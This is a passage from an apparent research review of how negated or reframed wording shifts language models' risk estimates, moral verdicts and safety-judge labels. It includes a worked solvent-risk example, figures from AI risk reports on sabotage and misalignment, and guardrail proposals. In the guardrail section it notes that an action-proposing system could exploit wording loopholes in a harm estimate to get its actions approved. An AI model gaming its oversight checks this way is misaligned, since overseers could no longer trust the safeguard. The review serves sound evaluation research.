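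It is unclear why the gaps shrank. Most of the facts counted against the gamble, which pushes a model towards the sure option under either wording. The prompt format also changed, because a model with cards first had to choose which ones to read. The cards also used both wordings. The benefits card described what people would keep and the worst-case card described what they would lose, so a model that read both saw something close to Zhang and colleagues' standard sentence.

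Part of the decline may also come from measuring the gap in percentage points. With cards, all six models chose the sure option at least 96% of the time under gain wording, and near 100% the same change in odds produces a smaller change in percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap fell from 27 points to 7, but in the researchers' statistical model, loss wording cut the odds of choosing the sure option to about an eighth (about −2.1 log-odds) both without cards and with four.

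Much of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one sure option, in which 400 people "will die for certain". With cards available, GPT-4.1 chose it in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%, while both chose the sure option at least 96.7% of the time in every other scenario. The scenario resembles a famous textbook problem about a disease outbreak, so the models may have been repeating a familiar answer. They may also have reacted to the mention of death. Without cards, paraphrasing the scenarios while keeping the same frame moved the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

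The researchers also gave the original scenarios to 198 students, who could open up to four cards. When students opened at most one card, they chose the sure option 19 percentage points less often under loss wording, but there was no clear difference when they opened more. The students decided how much to read, and the loss-worded scenarios always came last and covered different topics, so these results don't establish that information protects people from framing.

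This study complements the advice benchmark because its loss wording mostly uses words such as "lost" and "die" instead of "not". It shows that naming a bad outcome can change choices without negating a success. One phrase in the loss wording does negate a harm, describing the gamble as "a 1-in-3 chance that nothing is lost". Models preferred the gamble more often under this wording, but the description of the sure option also changed, from what would survive to what would be lost, so we can't attribute the shift to the negation.

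### Whether reasoning removes the effect

Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answered directly. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, might do better. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models and found that reasoning models were barely affected by whether the gambles involved gains or losses. Conversational models were strongly affected, more than the 360 people who answered the same questions.

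However, their gain and loss versions did not describe the same outcomes. In one pair, the gain version offered an 80% chance of winning $5,000 or a certain gain of $3,500, and the loss version turned the same amounts into losses. The gamble averages $4,000, so someone who cares only about averages should gamble in the gain version and take the certain loss in the loss version. Ge and colleagues counted a model as consistent if its preference reversed between the two versions. A person who took the certain gain and then gambled on the loss would also count as fully consistent, despite choosing the worse average both times.

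The reasoning models mostly chose the option with the better average outcome. This suggests that they calculated, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would treat "400 people will die" and "200 people will be saved" alike. Conversational models may have done badly because they favoured the same option whether the money was won or lost.

Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the other reasoning models in these gambles, yet it changed its advice in 32.6% of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. The information given in each task may explain the difference. The gambles state every amount and probability, so a model can calculate an answer. The person with the friend's startup doesn't say how much the investment might earn or lose, so no calculation settles what to do.

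Other results suggest that framing has less influence when there is something to calculate. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found framing effects in scenarios told in words. When he restated the scenarios as pure mathematics, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 judged the options equal every time, in both the gain and loss versions. *More or Less Wrong*, the study of numerical comparisons mentioned earlier, found that step-by-step reasoning sharply reduced, but did not eliminate, errors in the direction of the prompt's wording. Models often solved the problem correctly but then stated the answer with the comparative word from the prompt.

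Reasoning helped less in that study when the model had to write it in a fixed data format. Zhang and colleagues used such a format, with the recommendation first and the explanation last, so a model that did not reason privately gave its advice before explaining anything.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found no benefit from reasoning. He gave 30 management decisions to seven models from four developers and compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly. The decisions covered six biases, including framing, and each had a version with an irrelevant change designed to trigger the bias. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift, the reasoning models' answers shifted 0.031 more on average than those of the direct-answer models, with a confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. Any average reduction across the six biases is therefore probably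 small. But only five of the decisions tested framing, and the models did not reason for long. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens regardless of its budget, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620.

The framing effects in this experiment also ran in the opposite direction to those in people, for all seven models. Kraishan took his decisions from a benchmark by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. On that benchmark, 20 older models had shown an average framing effect of 0.41 in the human direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The two studies calculated their scores differently and five decisions are a small sample, so the change may not be general. Researchers should still report the direction of an effect as well as its size, because a company that corrected for the usual human bias could make such a model worse.

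### How patients phrase their questions

A user who has no probability to give may instead ask a question that leans one way and let the model find the answer in documents. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this with 6,614 pairs of medical questions, such as "Is [treatment] safe for [condition]?" and "Is [treatment] dangerous for [condition]?" Eight models answered both questions in each pair from the same summaries of clinical trials. Another model then judged whether each answer implied that the treatment increased the relevant outcome, decreased it or made no difference, or left the effect uncertain.

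Answers to oppositely worded questions agreed in 72.0% of cases. But when the researchers asked the same positive question twice, the answers agreed in only 76.2% of cases, so most of the disagreement did not come from the wording. The researchers did not compare two answers to the same negative question, so negative questions might just produce more variable answers. The agreement rates also don't show whether a question about danger made a model more pessimistic.

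The effect is much smaller than in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. This may be because the models here had evidence to read, or because they were scored on their conclusions about it, whereas Zhang and colleagues scored the advice itself.

Wording mattered more in longer conversations, where agreement was 70.7% for opposite wordings and 78.4% when the positive question was repeated. In these conversations, the simulated patient also reported a friend's experience and pressed for a conclusion, for example by ending a question about whether a treatment was dangerous with "right?" The models may have followed the patient's apparent opinion. Replacing medical terms with plain language made no significant difference.

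The questions combine negation and valence in different ways. "Does X work?" and "Does X not work?" differ by a "not", while "safe" and "dangerous" are opposites without one. The effect was largest for "How effective is X?" and "How ineffective is X?", where the prefix "in-" negates the adjective. All the question types showed some effect, so the effect doesn't require an explicit "not".

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) combined negation with leading questions in law, medicine and finance. For instance, given a case about someone who wanted to sue a shop, a model had to answer both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Nine open models often did well on average but almost never answered every version of a question correctly. That standard is strict because each case had at least 54 yes/no versions. A model that answered 95% of them correctly,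 with random errors, would get all 54 right in only 6% of cases. "Correct?" also invites agreement, like the rhetorical questions in Hasan and colleagues' test, so a wrong answer may reflect how the model interpreted "yes" and "no" more than its assessment of the case.

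## Verdicts on conduct and content when the question is negated

Many safety judgements are verdicts with no probability attached, as when a model calls a solvent "safe", agrees that a company should withdraw it, or labels a chatbot's reply "harmful". Researchers have varied negation more directly in questions that ask for verdicts than in questions about probabilities of harm. What these results imply for probabilities depends on how a model turns an estimate into a verdict.

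### From a probability to a verdict

Suppose the safety officer asks a model whether a solvent is acceptable, and the model rejects any solvent whose estimated chance of injuring someone reaches a certain limit. Suppose also that rewording the question adds 0.5 to the log-odds of every estimate. The table shows the verdicts before and after the rewording for two limits.

| Estimate before | Estimate after | Verdict with a 5% limit | Verdict with a 50% limit |
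|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | Accepts both times | Accepts both times |
| 4% | 6.4% | Accepts, then rejects | Accepts both times |
| 20% | 29.2% | Rejects both times | Accepts both times |
| 45% | 57.4% | Rejects both times | Accepts, then rejects |

The shift in log-odds is the same in every row, but it changes the verdict only if the estimate starts just below the limit, between 3.1% and 5% for the lower limit or between 37.8% and 50% for the higher one. The share of verdicts that flip therefore depends on how many cases are close to the limit, as well as on how strongly the wording affects the model. In a test that used only very safe and very dangerous solvents, no verdicts would flip.

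In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both shifts in a model's preference and flips in its majority choice. They gave three open models decisions such as which patient to treat first, then retold each case without changing the facts. They sampled several answers to each version and measured how often the model chose each option. For Qwen2.5-7B, the retelling flipped the majority choice in 32.3% of cases. These included 9.2% of cases where the preference shifted by less than 15 percentage points, as when an option falls from 52% of the answers to 48%. In another 16.9%, the preference shifted by at least 15 points but the majority choice stayed the same, so counting only flips would miss the change.

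The retellings stressed different values, time horizons or vivid details, and none tested negation. Also, the percentages are the chance that the model picks an option, not the chance that the option does harm.

A model may apply different thresholds to a question and its negated form. It might call a solvent "safe" only if the chance of injury is below 5%, and "dangerous" only if it is above 50%. It would then answer "no" to both questions about a solvent with a 20% chance of injury, without contradicting itself. Even when the two questions are exact opposites, a model that says "yes" only when it is at least 60% sure will answer "no" to both about a solvent it rates as 45% likely to be dangerous and 55% likely to be safe.

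Comparing verdicts therefore can't establish whether the underlying probabilities are coherent. The model in the earlier example gave a 4% chance of injury and a 90% chance of no injury. With a limit of 50%, both answers lead to "acceptable", so the verdicts no longer conflict, even though the probabilities still add up to only 94%.

### "They should" and "They should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested how negation affects moral verdicts. They gave 23 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter and has just worked at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal, such as "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery" or the same sentence with "should not". The researchers asked for 30 answers to each version and counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not"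 as endorsing the action.

A companion audit of 16 models used the same dilemmas, reply format and number of repetitions as the larger audit. The two audits have 15 models in common, and both report a statistically significant effect of wording in 61.9% of model-dilemma combinations. They probably share data, though neither reports this, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other. The table shows how often the models endorsed the action.

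| Models | "Should", 23-model audit | "Should not", 23-model audit | "Should", 16-model audit | "Should not", 16-model audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 29% | 80% | 24% | 77% |
| American commercial models | 25% | 40% | 25% | 34% |
| Chinese commercial models | 31% | 27% | 37% | 21% |

Both audits include the same eight American models, but the models' rates under "should not" differ by 6 points between the audits, so some of the answers must have been collected or processed differently.

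Negation had by far the largest effect on the small open models. In the 16-model audit, it also reduced how often two models gave the same verdict, from 73% under "should" to 59% under "should not". Part of this drop is expected because the average share of actions that models endorsed rose from about 28% to about 42%. Two models endorsing actions at random would agree 60% of the time at the first rate and 51% at the second.

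Elkins and Chun suggest that the small models reacted to words such as "rob the store" and ignored "not". If so, these models would agree equally often with both proposals. The rates were fairly close. The models agreed with the "should" proposal 29% of the time and with the "should not" proposal 20% of the time (they endorsed the action in the other 80%). But, as with complement sums, a habit of disagreeing with whatever the prompt proposes would also produce two low rates.

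### An index of sensitivity to wording

Both audits also used two longer proposals. In the robbery dilemma, one was that the parents should save their daughter even if they had to rob the store, and the other was that they should not save her if they had to rob it. Each audit measured a model's sensitivity to wording in a dilemma as its highest endorsement rate across the four versions minus its lowest. This difference is called the Negation Sensitivity Index in the 16-model audit and the Syntactic Variation Index in Elkins and Chun's. It is 0 if wording makes no difference and 1 if the model always endorses the action under one wording and never under another.

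For example, the small open models in the larger audit endorsed the actions at average rates of 29%, 80%, 46% and 97% under the four wordings. A single model with these rates in one dilemma would score 0.97 − 0.29 = 0.68. The group's average score was higher, at 0.81, because the wordings that produce the highest and lowest rates vary by model and dilemma, and averaging the rates first hides some of that variation. Both groups of commercial models had an average score of 0.36.

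The 97% comes from the proposal not to save the daughter, which does more than negate the original wording. A model may reject it because letting a child become disabled sounds cruel, not because it approves of robbery. The index still counts that rejection as an endorsement of robbing the store, so a high score can't be attributed to negation alone. Changing only "should" to "should not" moved the small models by 51 points, the American models by 15, and the Chinese models by 4 in the opposite direction.

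Chance also raises the index, since the highest of four measured rates will nearly always exceed the lowest. A model with a 50% chance of endorsing an action under every wording would still score about 0.19 on average with 30 answers per wording. Chance matters less for a model whose answers to the same prompt rarely vary. The 16-model audit corrected for chance by simulating models on which wording had no effect. The correction reduced Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.18 to 0.07 but GPT-5.1's only from 0.18 to 0.16.

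Reasoning sometimes improved the scores. In the larger audit, Grok 4.1 went from 0.48 without reasoning to 0.23 with it, while other model families improved less. The financial and business dilemmas, which include one about a chief executive who could save jobs by cutting the safety budget, produced higher scores than the medical ones. Each field had only two dilemmas, so the difference may be due more to the particular stories than to the fields.

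### When people read the answers

The endorsement rates depend on treating a rejection of "should not" as support for "should". But an action can be permissible without being required, so a person could reasonably reject both "She should take the better-paid job" and "She should not take the better-paid job". A model's "disagree" might also reflect uncertainty or an objection to the question.

To check this, two trained annotators in the 16-model audit read 198 responses, most of them to negated proposals, and classified the view each one expressed. The automatic measure had counted 102 of these as endorsing the action, but according to the annotators' final labels, 39 of the 102 (38%) did not. In 25 of those 39, the model's explanation opposed the action. The reply format put the verdict before the reasons, so a model could write "disagree" in response to "They should not rob the store"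 and then explain why robbing it would be wrong.

Only one of the 198 responses treated the action as permissible but not required, so the logical gap between rejecting "should not" and accepting "should" explains very little of the over-count. Most of the over-count came from verdicts that conflicted with the reasons the model gave. Such conflicts appeared in 32% of responses from small open models, compared with 5% from American commercial models and 3% from Chinese ones.

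The corrected figures change the main result. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, the audit estimated that 34% of responses to "should" and 26% of responses to "should not" actually endorsed the action. These rates combine all the models and come from a small sample, but they provide no evidence that simple negation made models more likely to endorse robbery or the other actions. The jump from 24% to 77% among small models is mostly due to unreliable one-word verdicts, which are still a serious fault if a company's software reads only the verdict.

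The audit also tried replacing the annotators with a language model. GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels for 81% of the responses, but it never used the categories for uncertainty and refusal. Such a judge would label "it depends on the dose" as a clear verdict for or against the solvent.

### Negated questions to safety judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge whether other models' replies are true or harmful. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether 14 of these judges gave compatible answers to opposite questions. For example, they asked a judge whether a text was toxic and, in a separate prompt, whether it was non-toxic. They counted the pair of answers as inconsistent if the judge said "yes" to both or "no" to both.

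The judges also assessed whether answers were truthful, whether sentences were grammatical, and whether a reply gave concrete help towards a prohibited goal. The last task is called jailbreak detection, because a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent. The table shows the percentage of inconsistent pairs for some of the judges.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
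|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% |

When GPT-5-mini answered identical prompts three times, its verdicts disagreed in only 0.8% of cases, so random variation explains little of its 5.7% inconsistency rate. A judge that answered at random would be inconsistent half the time. Llama 3.2 1B was inconsistent more often than that on three of the four tasks, which suggests that it often gave the same "yes" or "no" whether or not the question was negated.

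The strong judges were inconsistent in different directions. We can work this out using their overall rates of "yes" answers, which the study also reports. Across all the items, GPT-5 answered "no" to both questions in about 3.7% of cases and "yes" to both in about 1%. Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to both in about 6.6% and "no" to both in about 1.8%. We would expect these patterns if GPT-5's confidence threshold for answering "yes" were somewhat above 50% and Llama's somewhat below. The patterns resemble the preferences for "yes" or "no" that other models showed in logic tests.

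The results cover several kinds of opposite wording, and only the truthfulness questions used the word "not". Other questions paired "toxic" with "non-toxic" and "correct" with "incorrect", while the jailbreak questions asked whether the reply provided or avoided concrete guidance. Failures can be specific to one pair of opposites. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, almost always gave opposite answers for "correct" and "incorrect", but usually gave the same answer for "toxic" and "non-toxic".

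GPT-5 was least consistent on jailbreaks, where the negated question contained no "not" or negative prefix. For a reply describing a video game that glorified violence against civilians, GPT-5 answered that the reply provided concrete guidance because it listed specific features of the game. When asked the opposite question, it answered that the reply avoided concrete guidance because the description was too general. Another reply suggested stealing from donors through a fake charity. GPT-5 answered "no" when asked whether this reply provided concrete guidance, on the grounds that it was too vague, and "no" when asked whether it avoided such guidance, on the grounds that it was too specific.

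Hwang and colleagues describe these explanations as after-the-fact justifications. Both replies do seem borderline, so a small change in how the judge weighs the details could reverse the verdict. "Avoid" may also mean more than "not provide", since it can suggest the writer deliberately held something back.

For toxicity, truthfulness and grammar, one question in each pair named a good quality and the other a bad one, so the study's results can't separate the effect of polarity from that of valence. A judge could apply a stricter standard to questions about faults than to questions about merits, even if it interpreted every negation correctly.

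### Rewording without negation

A judge's verdict can also change when the prompt's wording changes but its polarity does not. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge assessed six models' replies to 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests. All 12 prompts defined harm the same way and asked for the verdict "harmful" or "not harmful", so their polarity was the same.

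Depending on the prompt, the judge labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies as harmful. Some prompts gave the judge an expert role or told it to examine each claim separately, but these differences mattered less than the exact phrasing. Among three prompts with the same role and method, the rate still varied by 20 percentage points, so the verdict changed for at least about a fifth of the replies. GPT-4.1's rate never varied by more than 2.1 points.

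Most of this variation came from copyright. The share of harmful verdicts on copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 and harassment did not vary at all. Because copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, they could change the overall rate by about 10 points, compared with less than 3 for the other six categories combined. Zhang suggests that copyright cases are more open to interpretation, such as when a reply paraphrases a protected text. This fits the threshold account, in which wording mainly changes verdicts in borderline cases. The study did not measure the judge's probabilities, and it had no human labels for checking which prompt gave the most accurate verdicts.

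These results make it harder to conclude that negation caused the inconsistencies Hwang and colleagues found, because their control repeated the same prompt without paraphrasing it. In the forecasting studies described earlier, some models were about as inconsistent under paraphrasing as under negation. In the decisions that Hwang, Kim and colleagues studied, paraphrasing alone changed between 14% and 22% of Qwen2.5-7B's choices on average.

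Scoring a negated question incorrectly can also make a judge look inconsistent. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that they withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly for this reason. The benchmark measures how often a judge gives the same verdict under two wordings, but one of the earlier prompts reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look less consistent than it was. A judge is consistent if it answers "yes" when asked whether a true statement is correct and "no" when asked whether it is incorrect, but a program that compares only the two words would record a disagreement. If the judge overlooked the negation and answered "yes" both times, the program would score it as consistent.

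The current version keeps polarity constant and compares each judge's self-agreement across wordings with its self-agreement when the same prompt is repeated. Among 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The largest reduction came when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, a scale on which a small shift in judgement can cross any of four boundaries instead of just one. But the reduction was still the largest when Bellibatlu and colleagues collapsed the scale to two values, so the extra boundaries can't fully explain it.

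## What this means for risk assessments written by models

A risk assessment usually passes through several steps before anyone acts on it, and wording can change the outcome at each one. Someone asks a model a question, and the model gives a number, which is then put into words. Another model may then summarise the text, and an official compares the summary with a limit.

### From question to decision

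Suppose the safety officer's company lowers its limit from 5% to 1% and defines harm as an injury to at least one worker during the first year. She asks the model how likely the solvent is to cause harm. It gives 0.8%, so the solvent passes. When a colleague asks how likely the solvent is to cause no harm, the same model gives 98.5%, which implies a 1.5% chance of harm and puts the solvent over the limit.

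The two answers add up to 99.3%, and their inconsistency score on Paleka and colleagues' measure is about 0.001, far below the 0.01 that counts as a failure. This model would therefore pass a general test of coherence, even though its answers fall on opposite sides of the limit.

The table follows both answers through the remaining steps, using the phrases on the IPCC's scale for climate reports.

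| Step | Question about harm | Question about no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model's number | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| Implied chance of harm | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Phrase | "exceptionally unlikely" to cause harm | "very likely" to cause no harm |
| Chance of harm that fits the phrase | below 1% | below 10% |
| Summary without the adverb | "unlikely" to cause harm | "likely" to cause no harm |
| Chance of harm that fits the summary | up to about a third | up to about a third |

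Turning the numbers into phrases makes the gap look larger. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, but the ranges that fit the phrases differ by a factor of ten. The summary then removes the gap, because both versions allow the same range, but the officer can no longer tell whether the solvent meets a 1% limit.

If a model describes a risk with a phrase without first giving a number, a reader has nothing to check the phrase against. Each later step should therefore keep the original number and the definition of harm.

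### How published risk reports word small risks

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The main conclusions in these reports are short verbal ratings, so a single word can matter a lot. Other developers may word their conclusions differently.

One of the risks is sabotage, in which a model's actions help to cause a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In a report on Claude Opus 4.6 a few months later, Anthropic rated it "very low but not negligible". Taken literally, the second phrase is slightly more worrying, because "not fully negligible" could also describe an almost negligible risk. But readers can't tell from the wording whether the estimate changed.

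In the same paragraph of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic argues that the model "does not pose a significant risk" of sabotage. This is compatible with "not negligible", because a risk can fall between negligible and significant. But the first phrase draws less attention to the risk than the second does, so quoting only the first makes the report sound more reassuring.

Summaries can also lose a word. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), a news story about the Opus 4.6 report, described the risk as "low, but not negligible", omitting the report's "very". A journalist wrote that summary, but a model could easily drop the same word. Anthropic made a similar mistake in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which describes the models' abilities and risks. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary's description of the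 alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates four threats in a table without probabilities. It rates automated research "very low", and both sabotage and known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rates new types of these weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Just below the table, the report summarizes all four risks as "low". This is true if "low" includes "very low", but someone who read only that summary would miss the differences between the ratings.

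In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company as explaining that its arguments supported "very low", but that it assessed the risk to be "only low" because of increased uncertainty. A hurried reader could easily take "only low" as reassurance, although it is a worse rating than "very low".

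This also means that "low" can stand for either a higher estimate or a less certain one. A probability can reflect both. In the earlier example, the 10% chance that the drug had a hidden flaw contributed nearly all of a patient's 3.09% risk.

The August report also shows how verbal probabilities can enter a calculation. For each kind of misalignment, it multiplies the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. According to thezvi, Anthropic claims that certain harms are "likely to be mitigated", but the calculation needs the share that gets through. With the average values from the review of health studies, "likely to be mitigated" leaves 28.1% of the harm, while "unlikely to get past the safeguards" would leave 17.7%, so the first wording makes the final risk 1.6 times as large. Anthropic may have had very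 different numbers in mind, which readers can't work out from the phrase.

A rating can also be unclear about which risk it covers. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that several paragraphs concerned only risks from failures like those it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks. A reader who applied the original text to all future risks would have misunderstood it even if they had read every probability correctly.

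Better wording can't make up for weak evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's objections included a lack of analytical rigour. Finding that an argument fails to establish a very low risk is different from finding that the risk is high, so the position of the "not" matters here too.

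Models already review risk assessments. thezvi mentions that the August report includes an official review by Claude, which raised a concern about how far Anthropic can trust its alignment tests when it knows in advance what they measure. Claude was reading claims about the safety of Claude models. Belem and colleagues found that models' own beliefs affect how they interpret other people's verbal probabilities, so a reviewing model may take "very unlikely" to mean something different from what the writers intended. The writers could detect this by asking the reviewer for a number for each phrase.

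### What official guidance recommends

Official scales reduce such misunderstandings by giving each phrase a range, but those mentioned earlier prescribe negative phrases for low probabilities.

Writers can avoid negative phrases such as "unlikely" by describing the opposite outcome. Juanchich and colleagues found that the IPCC's sixth report uses "likely" 26 times as often as "unlikely", though some of this difference may reflect what the scientists had to report. For low probabilities, Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases such as "a small probability".

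A company could follow this advice and still keep the official ranges. On the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely" is the only term reserved for risks below 1%. The company could instead write "a very small probability (below 1%)", which gives the same range but draws attention to the possibility of harm.

### When the probability itself decides

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI system's proposed action is to cause harm, and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a limit.

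Because nobody knows the true probability, they suggest a deliberately cautious estimate. They compare it to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data. If one of the theories is correct, the guardrail can avoid underestimating the risk by using the most pessimistic member's probability. Some theories are more plausible than others, so one version of the guardrail uses the highest probability among only those with enough support from the data.

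The researchers tested several guardrails in a simulated game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns, in which too large a reward caused an explosion. With a limit of 10% risk per action, even a guardrail given the true probabilities allowed frequent explosions, because small risks add up over many turns. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 turns is 1 − 0.9^25, or 93%. With a 1% risk per action, it is still 22%. The most cautious guardrails prevented most explosions, but only by rejecting almost every action, so they earned little reward.

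In the mathematics, harm is a fixed event whose probability doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. In a real system, a trained model might have to estimate that probability from a description in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for such a model's errors, and warn that the system proposing the actions might learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. Wording could be one such loophole. Under the 1% limit in the solvent example, a system that could choose the question would get its action approved by asking for the probability of harm instead of the probability of no harm.

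Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a different rule. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, includes a predictor that estimates the probability that statements are true. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm both if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. The paper gives requirements and mathematical arguments for such a system, but not a finished design.

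This rule limits how much an answer can raise the risk, not the level of risk. Suppose the limit is an increase of 0.5 in log-odds (an invented value). An answer that raises the chance of harm from 20% to 25% passes, because the increase is 0.29. An answer that raises it from 0.01% to 0.02% fails, because the increase is 0.69, even though it adds just one case in 10,000.

A limit on the increase offers some protection against the effects of wording, because a phrase that adds the same amount to the log-odds of harm in both estimates doesn't change the difference between them. This works only if both questions use the same wording. If one asked about harm and the other about no harm, the model that answered 0.8% and 98.5% would appear to show an increase of 0.64 in the log-odds, even if releasing the answer changed nothing.

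The rule also gives little protection against a pull towards 50%. Consider the person in the earlier example who estimates risks from ten imagined cases. When the underlying risk doubles from 1% to 2%, her average estimate rises only from 9.2% to 10%, an increase of 0.10 in log-odds.

Bengio and colleagues accept that a real predictor will never be perfectly consistent. They suggest testing it with paraphrases and contradictions, and setting limits cautious enough to allow for error. They also note that many answers, each acceptable alone, could together create an unacceptable risk. For example, ten answers that each add 0.4 to the log-odds would raise a 0.1% risk to 5.2%. The whole series needs its own limit.

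The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option. If the factory rejects the new solvent, it keeps the old one, which may injure more people. The officer should therefore compare the risks of the two solvents, using the same question for both.

### A check for a single assessment

The officer can find out whether wording changes the model's probabilities for a particular solvent by asking the four questions described earlier. She should include the same data and definitions of "harm" and "safe" in each prompt, and ask for a percentage with one decimal place. She should ask every question several times, each time in a new conversation.

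Repeating an identical prompt shows only how much the model's answers vary by chance. To include the effect of ordinary rewording, she can also vary the question's opening. *Latent Coherence* used "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The table shows invented answers from five conversations per question, sorted by the risk they imply. The averages are in log-odds, with the matching percentages beside them.

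| The solvent... | Five answers | Average log-odds of harm | Implied chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| will cause harm | 0.6%, 0.7%, 0.8%, 0.9%, 1.0% | −4.84 | 0.8% |
| will not cause harm | 98.9%, 98.7%, 98.5%, 98.2%, 98.0% | −4.18 | 1.5% |
| will be safe | 98.9%, 98.8%, 98.6%, 98.4%, 98.3% | −4.27 | 1.4% |
| will not be safe | 0.7%, 0.8%, 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.2% | −4.70 | 0.9% |

Before calculating averages, she should look for answers that are very different from the rest. If the model had missed one "not" and answered 1.5% instead of 98.5%, the average for the second question would imply a 7.5% risk. Five conversations may be too few to reveal such mistakes. If the model misses the "not" once in 20 conversations, she has a 77% chance of seeing no mistake in five. She would need 59 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

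Next, she measures the noise. Answers to the same question have a standard deviation of about 0.21 in log-odds, so an average of five answers typically varies by about 0.1. She can then compare the questions in pairs:

- The questions where "yes" means no harm imply a higher risk than those where "yes" means harm. The difference is 0.54.
- The questions with "not" imply a slightly higher risk than those without it. The difference is 0.11.
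- The "safe" questions and the "harm" questions differ by only 0.03.

Each of these differences would vary by about 0.1 through chance. Only the first is clearly larger than that, so the words "not" and "harm" are probably not the problem. The model may underestimate whatever outcome the question proposes, or it may rarely write percentages above 99%.

The officer should report the range as well as the average. The implied risk averages 1.1% but runs from 0.8% to 1.5% depending on how the question is worded. The 1% limit falls inside this range, so the model's answers can't establish whether the solvent passes, and she has good reason to order another test. A range of 0.2% to 0.4% would be at least as wide in log-odds, but the solvent would pass under every wording.

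She might prefer to reject any solvent for which even one answer exceeds the limit. This is cautious, but the more questions she asks, the more likely she is to reject a solvent whose estimated risk is below the limit. Suppose the model's estimate is 0.8% under every wording, and single answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds. One answer then has about a 23% chance of exceeding 1%, but the highest of four has about a 64% chance. She can reduce this problem by comparing the average answer to each question with the limit.

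At the prices reported in *Latent Coherence*, the check would cost from under one cent to about 90 cents for 20 short questions, depending on the model. Prompts with long toxicity reports would cost more.

### What averaging can and can't fix

Averaging the answers reduces random variation and partly cancels errors that raise the estimate under one wording and lower it under another, but it doesn't remove an error common to all the answers. If the model has based its estimate on a milder solvent and the true risk is 4%, all four answers may still imply a risk near 1%. Asking a thousand more times would make the average more precise without correcting this error. The officer needs outside evidence to discover it, such as injury records for similar solvents.

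Averaging can make an estimate worse. If the model's only fault is that it writes percentages above 99% too rarely, the answers near 0.8% are more accurate, and the average of 1.1% is too high.

*Latent Coherence* shows why the officer should separate noise from lasting inconsistency. It compared models' direct estimates with estimates calculated from several of their other answers. The average gap was 0.26 in log-odds for both GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. After the researcher corrected for variation between wordings, GLM had a remaining inconsistency of 0.11, which could be due to chance. Gemini's was 0.28, which was too large to be explained by chance. Averaging over wordings would therefore help GLM more than Gemini.

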